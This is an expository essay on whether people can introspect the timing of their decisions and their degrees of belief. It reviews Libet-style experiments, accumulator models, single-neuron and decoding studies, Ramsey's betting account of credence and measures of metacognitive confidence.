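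Averaging can also make the readiness potential appear to start earlier than it usually does. Suppose it begins 600 ms before half the movements and 200 ms before the other half. The average will start to change 600 ms before movement, although in half the trials the potential has not yet begun. Someone who compared that onset with the average W could find a gap of 400 ms even if awareness had closely followed the potential in many trials.

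### Waiting for a fluctuation

The most influential alternative comes from Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*. They propose that the brain times these movements with the same mechanism it uses for other decisions, bounded evidence accumulation, which adds up evidence until the total reaches a threshold. Unlike people judging moving dots, people who move whenever they like have almost no evidence to accumulate, so in their model the total reaches the threshold mostly because of random fluctuations in brain activity.

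If x is the current level of activity, the model changes it at each small step of time, Δt, roughly like this:

change in x = (I − kx)Δt + noise

I is a weak, constant push toward moving, which arises because the person knows the task is to move fairly soon. The term kx is a leak that drains activity faster as x rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that I is 0.1 and k is 0.5, so the push and the leak balance when x is 0.2. If the threshold is 0.3, activity would never reach it without noise. Noise makes activity fluctuate around 0.2, and eventually a large enough fluctuation reaches the threshold and the person moves.

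Random fluctuations would produce a smooth ramp because of how researchers calculate the average. Imagine a gambler who bets £1 on each toss of a fair coin and stops when she is £10 ahead. One toss before stopping she must have been £9 ahead, and three tosses before she was either £7 or £9 ahead. If we line up all her sessions by the moment she stopped and average backward, her winnings climb steadily toward £10. The coin was fair throughout, but the average makes it look as though it began to favour her well before the end. She had often reached £8 or £9 and then fallen back, but the average leaves out those near misses. The readiness potential likewise includes only activity that ended in a movement.

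Schurger and his colleagues tested the model by first finding the settings that best matched how long people waited before moving. With the same settings, the model closely reproduced the readiness potential from 3 seconds to 150 ms before the movement (r² = 0.96). This is better evidence for the model than if they had chosen the settings to fit the readiness potential itself.

They also tested a new prediction. People did Libet's task, but sometimes a click told them to press the button at once. If activity is always fluctuating, it will sometimes be near the threshold when the click comes, and people should then respond faster. As predicted, the voltage in the half-second before the click was more negative for the fastest third of responses than for the slowest third. People couldn't have been preparing for the click, because they couldn't predict it. The difference also wasn't due to people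 becoming readier to move later in the trial, because fast and slow responses were equally common throughout.

On this account, the brain decides when activity crosses the threshold, perhaps 150 ms before the button press. In the same experiment W averaged 152 ms before the press, so the long gap disappears. We shouldn't read too much into this agreement. The 150 ms estimate came from other signs that a movement is under way, such as a sudden increase in motor cortex excitability, and matching averages don't show that the crossing and W coincide on any particular trial.

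If Schurger and colleagues' model is correct, they have a good reason to apply the word "decision" to a later event, and the change is more than a relabeling. Activity half a second before a movement looks much like activity that doesn't lead to one, so at that point the person hasn't settled on moving. The threshold crossing is a better candidate for the decision because it ends the waiting.

They claim only that the readiness potential could be random fluctuation. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, later explored a version of the model with more realistic noise, in which each fluctuation depends on earlier ones. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, found evidence of a more orderly process as well. Their participants waited for a target to appear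 and could skip the wait. Brain recordings became more alike from trial to trial before people skipped by choice than before they skipped on instruction. The model could reproduce this only if the noise decreased before a self-initiated action. The brain may therefore prepare in a consistent way without having decided when to act.

### Neurons that change before W

Scalp electrodes pick up the combined activity of enormous numbers of cells. In *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011) recorded from individual neurons. Their twelve participants had epilepsy, and surgeons had implanted electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. The patients pressed a key whenever they felt the urge, then reported W using a clock like Libet's. On average, the W they reported was 193 ms before the key press.

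The researchers recorded 760 units, meaning single neurons or small clusters of them, in the medial frontal lobe, which contains areas involved in planning movement. In the 400 ms before W, 128 of these units (17%) were firing at a different rate than they had a second or two earlier, compared with 20 of 259 (8%) in the temporal lobe. One frontal neuron began to speed up about 700 ms before W and went from 4 spikes a second to 12, while others slowed down. Fifty-five of the frontal units had already changed their firing rate a second before W.

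These changes were clear enough to detect in single trials. A computer program learned to distinguish activity shortly before W from activity at the start of the run-up. It was right 73% of the time half a second before W using 37 units recorded together in one session, and nearly 90% of the time using 512 units pooled from different patients and sessions.

That is impressive, but it doesn't show that the patients had decided half a second before W. Every recording given to the program ended in a key press. A similar program could learn to distinguish the gambler's winnings five tosses before she stopped from her winnings fifty tosses before, though nothing was settled at either point. A harder test would be to monitor the neurons continuously and count how often the program predicted a movement that never came. Schurger and colleagues note that the readiness potential has not been an especially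 reliable signal for devices designed to detect when someone intends to move, and their model leads us to expect many false alarms.

Fried and colleagues also suggest that the feeling of will arises when the combined activity of such neurons crosses a threshold. Their account is quite close to Schurger's. They emphasise that the build-up is unconscious and comes first, whereas Schurger says it isn't yet a decision.

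Guggisberg and Mottaz report that Chun Siong Soon and colleagues (2008) used brain scans to predict which of two buttons people would press, up to seven seconds before the people said they had decided. But the predictions were right only 55–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A friend who knew that Marta was leaning toward the start-up could have predicted her choice at least as well a week earlier, when she hadn't yet decided. Early brain activity that makes one choice slightly more likely could be a leaning of this kind.

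### Choices that matter

The moment Libet's students picked had no consequences. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019), Uri Maoz and colleagues compared arbitrary choices with consequential ones. People pressed a button to choose between two charities. In some trials their choice affected which charity would get money, and in others both charities would get the same amount regardless. The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was largely absent before the consequential ones.

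This makes sense if random fluctuations can determine what someone chooses when she has no reason to prefer an option. When she cares about the result, her reasons should mostly determine her choice. Marta's choice between jobs is much more like the consequential choices, so the readiness potential may be a poor guide to decisions like hers. People may still become aware of consequential decisions only after making them, since another kind of brain activity could come first.

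### What W measures

Even if we knew when the brain decided, we would still have to rely on W, the reported time of awareness, to know when the person became aware of the decision. Some people, like Mele, may have nothing to report. In three of Libet's series, students said that a few of their movements had surprised them. Someone absorbed in a philosophical problem may get up and walk across the room voluntarily, without any earlier conscious intention. If an experimenter then asked when the intention began, the person would have to base the answer on something other than awareness of an intention.

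Han, Steinborn and Cao (2026), in *Decoding time from space*, review more than a century of research with clocks of this type. They treat a reported time as a sum:

reported time = t + ε₁ + ε₂

t is when the event happened, ε₁ is how long it took to reach awareness, and ε₂ is the net bias from reading and remembering the clock. The experimenter knows t for a sound and can measure the total error, but nobody knows any of the three values for a decision. A report of 170 ms before the movement could come from a decision 250 ms before the movement, a delay of 50 ms and a bias of 30 ms toward later times, or equally well from a decision 150 ms before the movement, the same delay and a bias of 70 ms toward earlier times.

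Libet used skin pulses to try to correct for errors in the times people reported. If a student reported the pulses 50 ms too early, Libet could move that student's W 50 ms later. But this correction works only if an intention reaches awareness as quickly as a skin pulse does and people misread the clock in the same way for both.

The errors can be large. In one study reviewed by Han and colleagues, a person's reports of when a sound occurred typically varied by about 111 ms from trial to trial. Averaging 40 reports would reduce the random part of this error to about 18 ms but wouldn't remove a constant bias. Average errors in timing sounds range from 166 ms too early in one study to 95 ms too late in another. In one experiment on decisions, 10–15% of the reported decision times were impossible because they came after the key press. People also report W closer to the movement when the clock's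 pointer turns faster or its dial has fewer marks.

Misreading the clock probably doesn't explain all of Libet's 350 ms, since his students would have had to report their awareness a third of a second too late on average. Fried and colleagues also shifted their patients' reported times by up to about 200 ms, which made little difference to how many neurons changed before W. But they couldn't cleanly separate W from the key press, which followed it closely. The start of the neural changes correlated about equally well with both (0.48 and 0.49), so the neurons may have had more to do with the movement than with awareness of an intention. An error far smaller than 200 ms could also reverse the order of W and Schurger's threshold crossing.

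Guggisberg and Mottaz suggest a different reason why W is late. Awareness of an intention may build up gradually, and people may report only the final stage, when they are sure. The early brain activity could then accompany conscious thoughts that don't yet amount to a decision. However, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) used probes instead of a clock in *Probing for intentions* and concluded that the early readiness potential doesn't reflect awareness of preparing to move.

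### Events after the movement

Events after a movement can change W, the time at which people report becoming aware of their intention to move, which suggests that W doesn't simply record when they became aware of it. In 2007, Hakwan Lau, Robert Rogers and Richard Passingham applied magnetic stimulation to the medial frontal cortex just after people had moved. People then reported that their intention had begun earlier, and that the movement had happened later, than they did without effective stimulation. In 2009, William Banks and Eve Isham played a tone shortly after people pressed a button. The later the tone came, the later people said they had decided.

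In Banks and Isham's experiment, people seem to have used the tone as evidence of when they pressed the button, and worked backward from there to the decision. Carruthers would expect this, but the results don't show that people infer the whole of W. Someone could have a rough memory of deciding and use the tone to make it more exact, as we might use a receipt to work out when we had lunch. Also, not every change in feedback has an effect. In *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, Shum, Galang and Brass (2025) found no effect when they changed the bodily sensations that accompany the movement.

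Paying close attention to an intention might also make it seem to start earlier than it did. *Free will debates* (Klemm, 2010) describes brain-imaging work by Lau's group in which people with more activity in a motor area while timing their movements judged that the movements happened earlier. Data on intentions showed a similar pattern.

### Is there an exact moment of awareness?

All these studies assume that there is a true time of awareness, which W may or may not match. Daniel Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne denied this in *Time and the Observer* (1992), arguing that the brain has no single place where information must arrive to become conscious. Different parts of the brain register an event at different times, and none of these times is the moment of awareness. They compared asking for that moment to asking exactly when the British Empire learned of the truce that ended the War of 1812.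 Officials in different places learned of it on different days, so the question has no exact answer.

The delayed tones can illustrate their point. Perhaps a person was aware of deciding at one moment, and the tone then altered her memory of it. Dennett and Kinsbourne would call this explanation Orwellian, after the rewritten histories in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Or perhaps she became aware of deciding only after her brain had taken the tone into account, so her experience was misleading from the start. They would call this explanation Stalinesque, after show trials with scripted evidence. In either case, she would remember the decision the same way and give the same report. Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that over such short intervals there is no fact about which explanation is correct.

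Critics replied that there can be a fact about the timing even if nobody can discover it by asking her. Ned Block argued that Dennett and Kinsbourne assume without argument that experience is no more than what people can report. Neuroscientists might also find a kind of brain activity that occurs whenever people are clearly aware of something, and check whether it came before or after the tone. Dennett and Kinsbourne could answer that choosing one kind of activity as the mark of awareness already assumes that awareness begins at one point in the process.

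The importance of this for Libet's argument depends on how long the uncertain interval is. People become aware of things in some order, and Marta clearly knew about the job offers before she accepted one. If the interval is only a few tens of milliseconds, an unconscious decision could still come 350 ms before awareness, provided the readiness potential is a decision. But if the brain decides only when activity crosses a threshold, and W falls at almost the same time, there may be no fact about which came first.

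## Can a reported moment of decision be matched to a particular brain event?

In Schurger's experiment, the average W was close to the estimated time of the threshold crossing, but the two may not have coincided on single trials. Suppose a brain event comes 300 ms before the movement in one trial and the person reports 100 ms, then in the next trial the event comes at 100 ms and the person reports 300 ms. The event times and the reports both average 200 ms, although each report was wrong by 200 ms.

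An experimenter who wants to match reported decisions to a brain event should look for four things:

- *Agreement on single trials.* When the event comes early, the person should report an early time, and when it comes late, a late one. A constant delay between the two would do no harm.
- *A shared response to intervention.* Anything that brings the event forward by 100 ms should bring the report forward by about as much. If the report moves and the event doesn't, something else is affecting the report.
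- *The right content.* The event should differ according to what the person decided. Marta might feel a surge of relief after every decision, but it could be the same surge whether she had chosen the hospital or the start-up.
- *No equally good rival.* If one event always triggers another 50 ms later, both will agree with the report and both will respond to the same interventions. An experimenter could tell them apart only by breaking the link between them.

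Even a match that passed all four tests would leave the question of identity open.

### Adding up evidence

The best-developed candidate is the threshold crossing in bounded evidence accumulation. Imagine someone judging whether a cloud of flickering dots is drifting right or left. Every 50 ms her brain takes a sample of the motion, which is positive if it favours right and negative if it favours left. She settles on "right" if the total reaches +6 and on "left" if it reaches −6. (These numbers are invented.)

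| Time (ms) | Sample | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | +2 | 2 |
| 100 | −1 | 1 |
| 150 | +3 | 4 |
| 200 | −2 | 2 |
| 250 | +3 | 5 |
| 300 | +2 | 7 |

She decides on "right" at 300 ms and stops adding samples. If the next two samples were −4 and −5, adding them would bring the total down to −2, which favours left. With thresholds of +4 and −4, she would have decided at 150 ms, on less evidence. When the motion is strong, most samples point the same way, so she decides faster and makes fewer mistakes.

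In *Piercing of Consciousness as a Threshold-Crossing Operation*, Kang, Petzschner and colleagues (2017) used this link between speed and accuracy to check people's reports of when they decided. Five participants watched moving dots for 0.2 to 0.8 seconds while a clock hand turned on the screen. The dots vanished, and 0.2 to 0.8 seconds later a tone signaled participants to move a cursor to the left or right target. They then set the clock hand to where it had been when they felt they had decided. Because they answered only after a delay, they couldn't simply report when they had moved.

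People generally reported earlier times when the motion was stronger. Kang and colleagues fitted an accumulation model to these reported times alone, without using the choices. In the model, B is the height of the threshold and κ is how much evidence a person gets from motion of a given strength. With no net motion, the model takes B² seconds on average to reach a threshold, and κ determines how quickly this time shrinks as the motion gets stronger, so the reported times are enough to estimate both. The same two numbers then predict how often the person will answer "right":

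P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2Bκ(C − C₀)))

C is the strength of the motion, roughly the share of dots moving together, and is positive for rightward motion. C₀ is a small bias toward one side. For the first participant, B was 0.62, κ was 40.4 and C₀ was 0.007. Based on the reported times, we should expect this person to answer "right" on 78% of trials when C is 0.032 and on 95% when it is 0.064.

Such predictions closely matched the choices of four of the five participants. The fifth chose much as the others did, but his reported times did not predict his choices.

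The participants might have been using the clock to rate how hard each trial felt. To check, Kang and colleagues replaced the reported times with other curves that also rose with difficulty, and even modest distortions made the predictions much worse. On trials in which the dots were visible for only 200 ms, people were generally less accurate but reported earlier times, the opposite of what we would expect if they set the clock earlier when they felt more confident.

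Another test comes closer to single trials. The dots' motion fluctuates from moment to moment, and these fluctuations should affect the answer only until the person decides. To estimate when each decision occurred, the experimenters subtracted the participant's estimated delay from the reported time. They then selected the trials in which the estimated decision time fell near the middle of the display. In those trials, fluctuations in the first half influenced the choice more than those in the second half. The difference was significantly smaller in trials where the estimated decision came at other times.

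Kang and colleagues inferred the threshold crossing from people's choices and reported times, without recording brain activity. Such inferences can work. In *Stable choice coding in rat frontal orienting fields*, Boyd-Meredith, Piet and colleagues (2022) used a model fitted only to rats' behaviour to predict when the animals would change their minds. The model could account for reversals in the firing of frontal neurons. But nobody has shown that neurons in Kang's participants crossed a threshold at the inferred times.

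The study provides fairly good evidence for a match on single trials, and changing the strength of the motion shifted the reported times as it should have shifted the threshold crossing. The content of the reports also fits, since the model has one threshold for each answer. But the study has trouble ruling out other events as the match. The estimated delay between the crossing and the reported time was 131 ms for one of the four successful participants and 790 ms for another. On the second person's fitted values, the average reported time on the hardest trials falls about half a second after the dots had disappeared. Kang and colleagues reasonably attribute such delays partly to errors in reading and remembering the clock. However, any event that follows the crossing after a fairly constant delay, such as silently saying "right", would fit the reports just as well.

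People asked when they decided might instead report when the motion became clearly visible. In *Delayed Perceptual Awareness in Rapid Perceptual Decisions* (Gregori-Grgič, Balderi and de'Sperati, 2011), eight people had to judge the direction of moving dots before they were ready, then rate how clearly they had seen it. Even when they said they had not seen the direction, they were right 68% of the time. With the strongest motion, answers were 99% correct about 600 ms after the dots appeared, while the ratings of clarity were still rising. This doesn't refute Kang, because a forced guess is not the end of deliberation and seeing a direction is not the same as feeling that one has decided. However, people also see strong motion clearly sooner than weak motion, so the decision times they report could still reflect when they saw the motion clearly.

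### Recording the motor cortex

*Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* (Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues, 2025) had both recordings and reports, but from only one person, a 27-year-old man with a spinal cord injury who could not move his hands. Surgeons had implanted 96 electrodes in the hand area of his motor cortex, the last stage in the cortex before commands go to the muscles. A computer program, the decoder, learned to recognise when he was trying to close his right hand. Once its output passed a threshold, a sleeve of electrodes stimulated his forearm and his hand closed around a ball. A tone followed 300 ms later.

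This arrangement let the experimenters separate intention from movement by closing his hand when he hadn't intended to close it, or leaving it still when he had. He watched a clock like Libet's and reported when he had intended to move, when his hand had moved or when the tone had sounded.

Noel and colleagues compared a "subjective" time of intention, which the participant reported, with an "objective" one, the first moment in a trial when the decoder's output rose five standard deviations above its usual noise. On average, this moment came about 70 ms before the decoder triggered a movement. The label "objective" is too strong, since a different decoder or a stricter cut-off would have given a different time.

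In trials where he intended to move but his hand stayed still, neurons began to fire more strongly an average of 14 ms after the subjective time. The firing did not line up this way with the "objective" time. The researchers also shifted each reported time at random to test how much error the result could tolerate, and concluded that the firing and the reported intention coincide to within about 120 ms.

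The apparent close match of 14 ms is based on the man's reported times, which were far from accurate. He put his hand movements about 455 ms before they happened and the tones about 512 ms before they sounded. If he misjudged the timing of his intentions by a similar amount, he became aware of them nearly half a second after the firing began.

On single trials, the participant's reported time of intention agreed only weakly with neural activity. The researchers examined 66 neurons from the first day of recording. In eight of them, the amount of firing in the second before a movement correlated with the reported time. At the usual 5% significance level, about three would do so by chance.

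The interventions raise a bigger problem, because they show that the rise in the decoder's output can't be all that determines the reported time. The participant reported his intention about 597 ms before the movement when his hand closed, but about 796 ms before the movement would have started when the experimenters kept his hand from closing. Yet the decoder's output rose to the threshold as usual in both cases and differed only afterwards. Noel and colleagues interpret the shift in his reports as a kind of attraction, in which people perceive an intention and the resulting action as closer together in time than they otherwise would. The time at which firing began might also have changed in a way the decoder missed, but this hasn't been shown.

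The task also provides little evidence about content, because closing the hand was the only movement he made in the main trials. But the decoder could distinguish closing from opening, and it never opened his hand when he was supposed to close it.

There are other obvious candidates, including the changes in activity that Fried's team found in frontal neurons well before W. Even within this man's motor cortex, the combined activity of many neurons differed between intended and unintended movements about a second before the hand closed. Noel and colleagues don't claim that intentions originate in the motor cortex, and they point out that their results are correlational. They also warn that the man's brain may have adapted to such a device after more than five years of use.

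### Interrupting people before they act

People give clock reports after they move, and the movement itself can distort the reports. Matsuhashi and Hallett (2008), in *The timing of the conscious intention to move*, therefore probed people's intentions before they moved, using tones played at random times. People moved a finger whenever they liked. If they already intended to move when a tone sounded, they had to cancel the movement, and otherwise they ignored the tone. Tones that came during an intention would usually prevent the movement, so the movements that did happen should rarely have had a tone in the period just before them, except at the very end, when it was too late to stop. The length of this gap in the tones shows roughly how long people had been intending to move. The estimate placed the start of the intention 1,420 ms before the movement, over a second earlier than Libet's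 W.

Matsuhashi and Hallett explained the difference with two thresholds. Once preparation for a movement passes the lower threshold, people can notice their intention if something prompts them to check. They notice it without a prompt only when preparation passes the higher threshold, shortly before they move. If this is right, an experimenter who interrupts people and one who asks them afterwards will match their reports to different brain events, and both may be correct.

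The tone might also create what it is meant to detect, because someone who has been vaguely thinking about moving may hear it and conclude that she was about to move.

Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, applied the probe method to typing, a more natural activity. Across two experiments, 51 touch-typists had a minute to type as many words as they could from a category such as animals. Occasionally a tone interrupted them between words, and they reported whether they had been about to type their next word. If so, they also gave the word.

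Because of the interruption, the researchers couldn't observe when the person would have typed the word, so they estimated this from the person's usual gaps between words. The chance of a "yes" passed 50% about 1.1 seconds before the estimated start of typing in one experiment and 1.3 seconds before it in the other. These times are rough. The 95% confidence interval in the first experiment ran from 0.4 to 1.8 seconds, and using simulations to correct for bias raised both estimates to between 1.8 and 1.9 seconds.

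In the second experiment, Huang and colleagues recorded brain activity from the scalp and analysed data from 26 people. They found a slow negative signal in the one second before the tone. It resembled the readiness potential and was stronger when people went on to say yes. This evidence is useful because the recordings were aligned to tones instead of movements, so they included moments when people had no intention to report. The result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that people invent their intentions only after they act, since these people had not yet acted.

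Asking for the word let the researchers test whether brain activity matched the word people reported. A touch-typist starts "frog" with the left hand and "lion" with the right, so the word shows which hand she would have used first. Before "yes" answers, activity had shifted toward the side of the brain that controls that hand. Huang and colleagues call this modest evidence. The effect was significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.03), but weakened to p = 0.08 when they reanalysed 20 of the participants with a different electrical reference. They couldn't look for the same shift before "no" answers, because people who said no didn't name a word. In some of those trials too, the brain may have been preparing one hand without the person knowing.

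This study tests more directly than any other here whether brain activity fits what a person says she was going to do, but its evidence about single trials is weaker. Each answer came from one trial, while the brain signals were averaged over many, and the researchers didn't use the signal in a given trial to predict the answer. They also didn't change the brain activity to see whether the answers changed.

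"Yes" might instead mean that a word had come to mind, not that the person had decided to type it, since she has to think of a word before she can prepare to type it. People also said yes more often early in the minute, when words come easily. The signal before the tones was larger than the one before uninterrupted typing. It should have been smaller if it were just a blurred version of that signal. Huang and colleagues suspect that it was larger because the tones were more likely to fall in long gaps, when people may have been searching harder for a word.

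### Following a decision as it forms

Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time*, studied two monkeys, so they had no introspective reports. But they could follow a decision in a single trial far more closely than any of the experiments with people could. The monkeys judged the direction of moving dots while 192 electrodes recorded from their motor and premotor cortex. Every 10 ms, a decoder turned the latest activity into one number, positive if it predicted a choice of "right" and negative if it predicted "left". The number gives the odds on a logarithmic scale, so +3 means odds of about 20 to 1 on "right", or a probability of about 95%.

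The researchers first tested how well these values predicted the monkeys' choices. They stopped the dots as soon as the value reached a chosen level, and the monkey had to answer at once. On average, the frequency of the predicted choice differed from its predicted probability by less than two percentage points. The value from a particular trial also improved predictions more than an average value did. The motion on the screen alone predicted 74.5% of one monkey's choices and 71.5% of the other's. Adding the average decoded value for trials of that kind raised these figures by two or three percentage points, and adding the value from the trial itself raised them by more than ten.

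Next, they stopped the dots when the value switched from clearly favouring one side to clearly favouring the other. They found 2,712 of these switches, which they call changes of mind. The switches were more common when the motion was weak, happened mostly early in the trial and corrected mistakes more often than they introduced them. Behavioural studies had already found all three patterns. Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues had found similar reversals when monkeys chose freely between targets (*Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex*, 2015). They had also found moments when the brain seemed slow to form any plan and the animals hesitated too.

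It is less clear that the monkeys had already decided when the decoded value switched. They might have still been undecided and only changed which answer they favoured, just as Marta favoured the start-up for two days before settling on it.

In the last experiment, Peixoto and colleagues added 200 ms of extra motion, too weak to be obvious, when the decoded value reached a chosen level. The extra motion shifted both the decoded value and the monkey's choice in its direction, but it had less effect when the value was already far from zero or the monkey had been watching for longer. If the brain kept adding up evidence, the same extra motion should always have had the same effect. The results fit a threshold that falls with time, beyond which new evidence has little effect. We would expect sensitivity to new evidence to drop like this when deliberation ends, so the drop is better evidence of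 a decision than accurate prediction is.

This is the strongest of these studies for matching a brain event to a *choice*. The decoded value tracks single trials, its sign shows which option the monkey favours, and an intervention affects both the value and the choice. But the value might reflect a decision made elsewhere. Peixoto and colleagues call it only a proxy for the brain's decision state, computed from a small sample of neurons, and earlier work on a different region, the prearcuate cortex, had predicted choices about as accurately.

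These experiments don't show whether or when a monkey is aware of deciding. According to Stanford University's *Stanford researchers observe decision making in the brain*, members of the team had begun repeating them with people who have similar implants. Unlike the monkeys, a person could use Kang's clock to report when she felt she had decided, or answer a probe while the dots were still moving. If extra motion had stopped affecting her choice and she still said she was undecided, she might be slow to notice her decisions, or her reports might be about some later event. The researchers could then make the motion stronger or weaker and check whether the gap between decision and report stayed the same. It should stay fairly constant if she notices her decisions after a steady delay, but there would be no particular reason to expect that if she were reporting something else.

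## Can people introspect their degrees of belief?

Marta also told her friend that she was about 70% sure the start-up would survive. She probably didn't arrive at this figure by watching what she did. If she introspected it, there must have been something in her mind to find, and the obvious candidate is a feeling of confidence.

In his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, Frank Ramsey rejected the idea that people can perceive how strongly they believe something by how strongly they feel about it. He observed that people have almost no feeling about the things they believe most firmly, because they take them for granted. A person would stake nearly anything on the floor holding their weight, yet they feel nothing about it. Ramsey proposed that the degree of a belief is, roughly, the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it.

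In his example, a traveller at a crossroads thinks he knows the right road but could walk across a field to ask someone. Let p be his degree of belief that he is right, r the value of reaching the right place, w the value of reaching the wrong one, and f the cost of the longest walk he would make to ask. Carrying on without asking is worth pr + (1 − p)w on average. Asking is worth r − f, because he will then certainly go the right way. For the longest walk he would make, these are equal, so

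p = 1 − f / (r − w)

Suppose r is 100 and w is 0. If he would accept up to 30 units of inconvenience from the walk, his degree of belief is 0.7. If he would accept only 10, it is 0.9. He may have no idea what his degree of belief is.

### When the report and the bet disagree

Now suppose Marta tells her friend that she is 90% sure the start-up will survive. The friend offers her a ticket that pays £1,000 if it does, and Marta refuses to pay more than £700. If she cared only about the money and valued every pound equally, a credence of 0.9 would make the ticket worth £900 to her.

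On Ramsey's dispositional view, her credence is 0.7 and she is wrong about it. If credences are feelings, her credence is 0.9, provided she feels that sure, though it is unclear what would make a feeling 0.9 strong rather than 0.8. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti went further than Ramsey and defined a degree of belief as the price at which someone would bet. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a note from 1929, Ramsey gave up his psychological reading of these numbers and treated probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

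On an interpretive view, her credence is the number that makes the best sense of everything she says and does, much as in Ku's criteria for choosing a map. Her bid for the ticket is only one piece of evidence. Someone with a credence of 0.9 would also bid no more than £700 if losing £700 mattered nine times as much to her as gaining £300, which is possible if her rent is due. The job offers provide another test. If the hospital improved its offer until it was worth 80 to her, she would switch to it at a credence of 0.7, where the start-up is worth 76, but not at 0.9, where it is worth 92. If she turned down the hospital's improved offer, an interpreter could reasonably believe her "90%" and attribute her low bid to the rent.

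Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007) that we can't define credence by betting. They imagine a Zen monk who is indifferent to everything that might happen. He can think rain is likely, but no bet reveals this because he doesn't care whether he wins. Other people's bets can misrepresent their beliefs because they dislike gambling or are bluffing. In all these cases, the betting price depends on what people want as well as what they believe.

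Offering a bet can also change the credence it is supposed to measure. Rabinowicz and Eriksson, in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, point out that whether people accept a bet depends on what they would believe once it was offered. If the start-up's accountant offers Marta the ticket cheaply, she will wonder whether he knows something she doesn't. Placing the bet might even affect the outcome, since she could work harder to save the company with £1,000 at stake. Her credence that the company will survive can therefore differ from her credence that it would survive if she bet on it, a point that *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* makes in general terms.

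Eriksson and Hájek also reject attempts to define credence through preferences more generally. One problem, raised by Lyle Zynda in 2000, is that the same preferences fit more than one description. If Marta's choices maximise expected utility with a credence of p, we can also describe her as having a belief of strength 9p + 1 and following a different rule for choosing, so that a credence of 0.7 becomes a strength of 7.3. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that "degree of belief" is a basic concept, which, like many scientific concepts, we understand through its place in our theories, in this case those of belief and decision.

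These objections work against defining credence in terms of bets, but bets are still useful evidence of it. If Marta says 90% but acts as if at 70% in every setting, including ones where money and risk don't matter, it is hard to see what makes 90% her credence. If only her bid for the ticket suggests 70%, the bid is more likely to be misleading than her report. Marta may also have no exact credence, in which case "about 90%" and a bid of £700 could both be rough expressions of the same state.

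How easily someone can know her credence that a start-up will succeed depends on whether credence is a feeling or a disposition to act. She could notice a feeling directly, but to know a disposition she has to know what she would do, and she may never have faced a similar choice. Or she could follow Evans and consider the start-up's accounts instead of her mind. That would give her a sensible estimate of its chances, but not necessarily the one that guides her actions.

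### Measuring confidence

Psychologists usually avoid this dispute by checking confidence against accuracy. *Nonlinear neural network dynamics accounts for human confidence in a sequence of perceptual decisions* describes two common methods. People judge something, such as which way dots are moving, and then either rate their confidence or choose whether to take a safe option that pays less. Confidence here means the person's credence that her answer is correct. Marta's 70% was about the start-up, not about whether she chose the right job. In the dot task, confidence in an answer matches credence about the dots, because the answer "left" is correct exactly when the dots are moving left.

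Someone is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers she gives with 70% confidence are correct, and likewise for other levels of confidence. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well her confidence separates her correct answers from her errors. A person who says "75%" every time and gets 75% of answers right is perfectly calibrated but has no metacognitive sensitivity. If she instead said "99%" whenever she was right and "90%" whenever she was wrong, her sensitivity would be perfect but she would be badly overconfident.

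To measure sensitivity fairly, researchers have to allow for how well people do the task itself. The standard measure of that is d′ ("d-prime"). It assumes that the evidence on each trial is a sample from one of two overlapping bell curves, here one for rightward motion and one for leftward motion. d′ is the distance between their peaks, in standard deviations. As *Decision-Making and Consciousness* explains, people can change how much evidence they require before giving an answer, but this doesn't change how much the curves overlap. We can calculate d′ from two rates:

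d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is how often the person says "right" when the motion is rightward, F is how often she says it when the motion is leftward, and z converts a proportion to a position on the standard bell curve. If H is 77.3% and F is 22.7%, then d′ is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5.

Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced a matching measure for confidence, meta-d′, in 2012. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need for its confidence to separate correct answers from errors as well as the person's does. Suppose our participant has a d′ of 1.5 and a meta-d′ of 1.2, and calls her confidence either "high" or "low". If she says "high" on 52% of her correct answers, the calculations for errors come out like this:

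| | "High" when correct | "High" when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer with a d′ of 1.5 | 52% | 18% |
| Participant with a meta-d′ of 1.2 | 52% | 24% |

Her ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1.2/1.5 = 0.8. Some of the information used in her answers didn't reach her confidence ratings, or noise was added to it on the way. The ratio can also exceed 1, for example if someone notices just after answering that she pressed the wrong button.

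A high ratio doesn't show that someone is introspecting, though. Slow answers are more often wrong, so she could score quite well by noticing how long she took, and so could an onlooker with a stopwatch. To find out whether she has any private information, experimenters would need to compare her with such an onlooker, as Morris and colleagues did for people's reports of their reasons.

### Choice and confidence in the same neurons

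Monkeys can't rate their confidence, but they can make bets of the kind Ramsey used to measure degrees of belief. Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons in the Parietal Cortex*, had monkeys judge the direction of moving dots for a reward. On some trials, the monkeys could instead look at a third target for a smaller but certain reward. They chose this sure bet more often when the motion was hard to judge. They were also more accurate when they turned the sure bet down than when it wasn't available, even on exact replays of the same dots. Their bets therefore depended partly on something inside them that varied from one viewing to the next, and not just on having learned which displays were difficult.

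The recordings came from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where neurons fire faster as evidence builds for the target they represent. According to *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* (2023), these neurons fired most when the monkey chose their target, least when it chose the opposite one, and at an intermediate rate when it took the sure bet. Their activity therefore carried information about both choice and confidence. The researchers told the University of Washington that even a two-way choice leaves behind "a quantity that represents a degree of belief".

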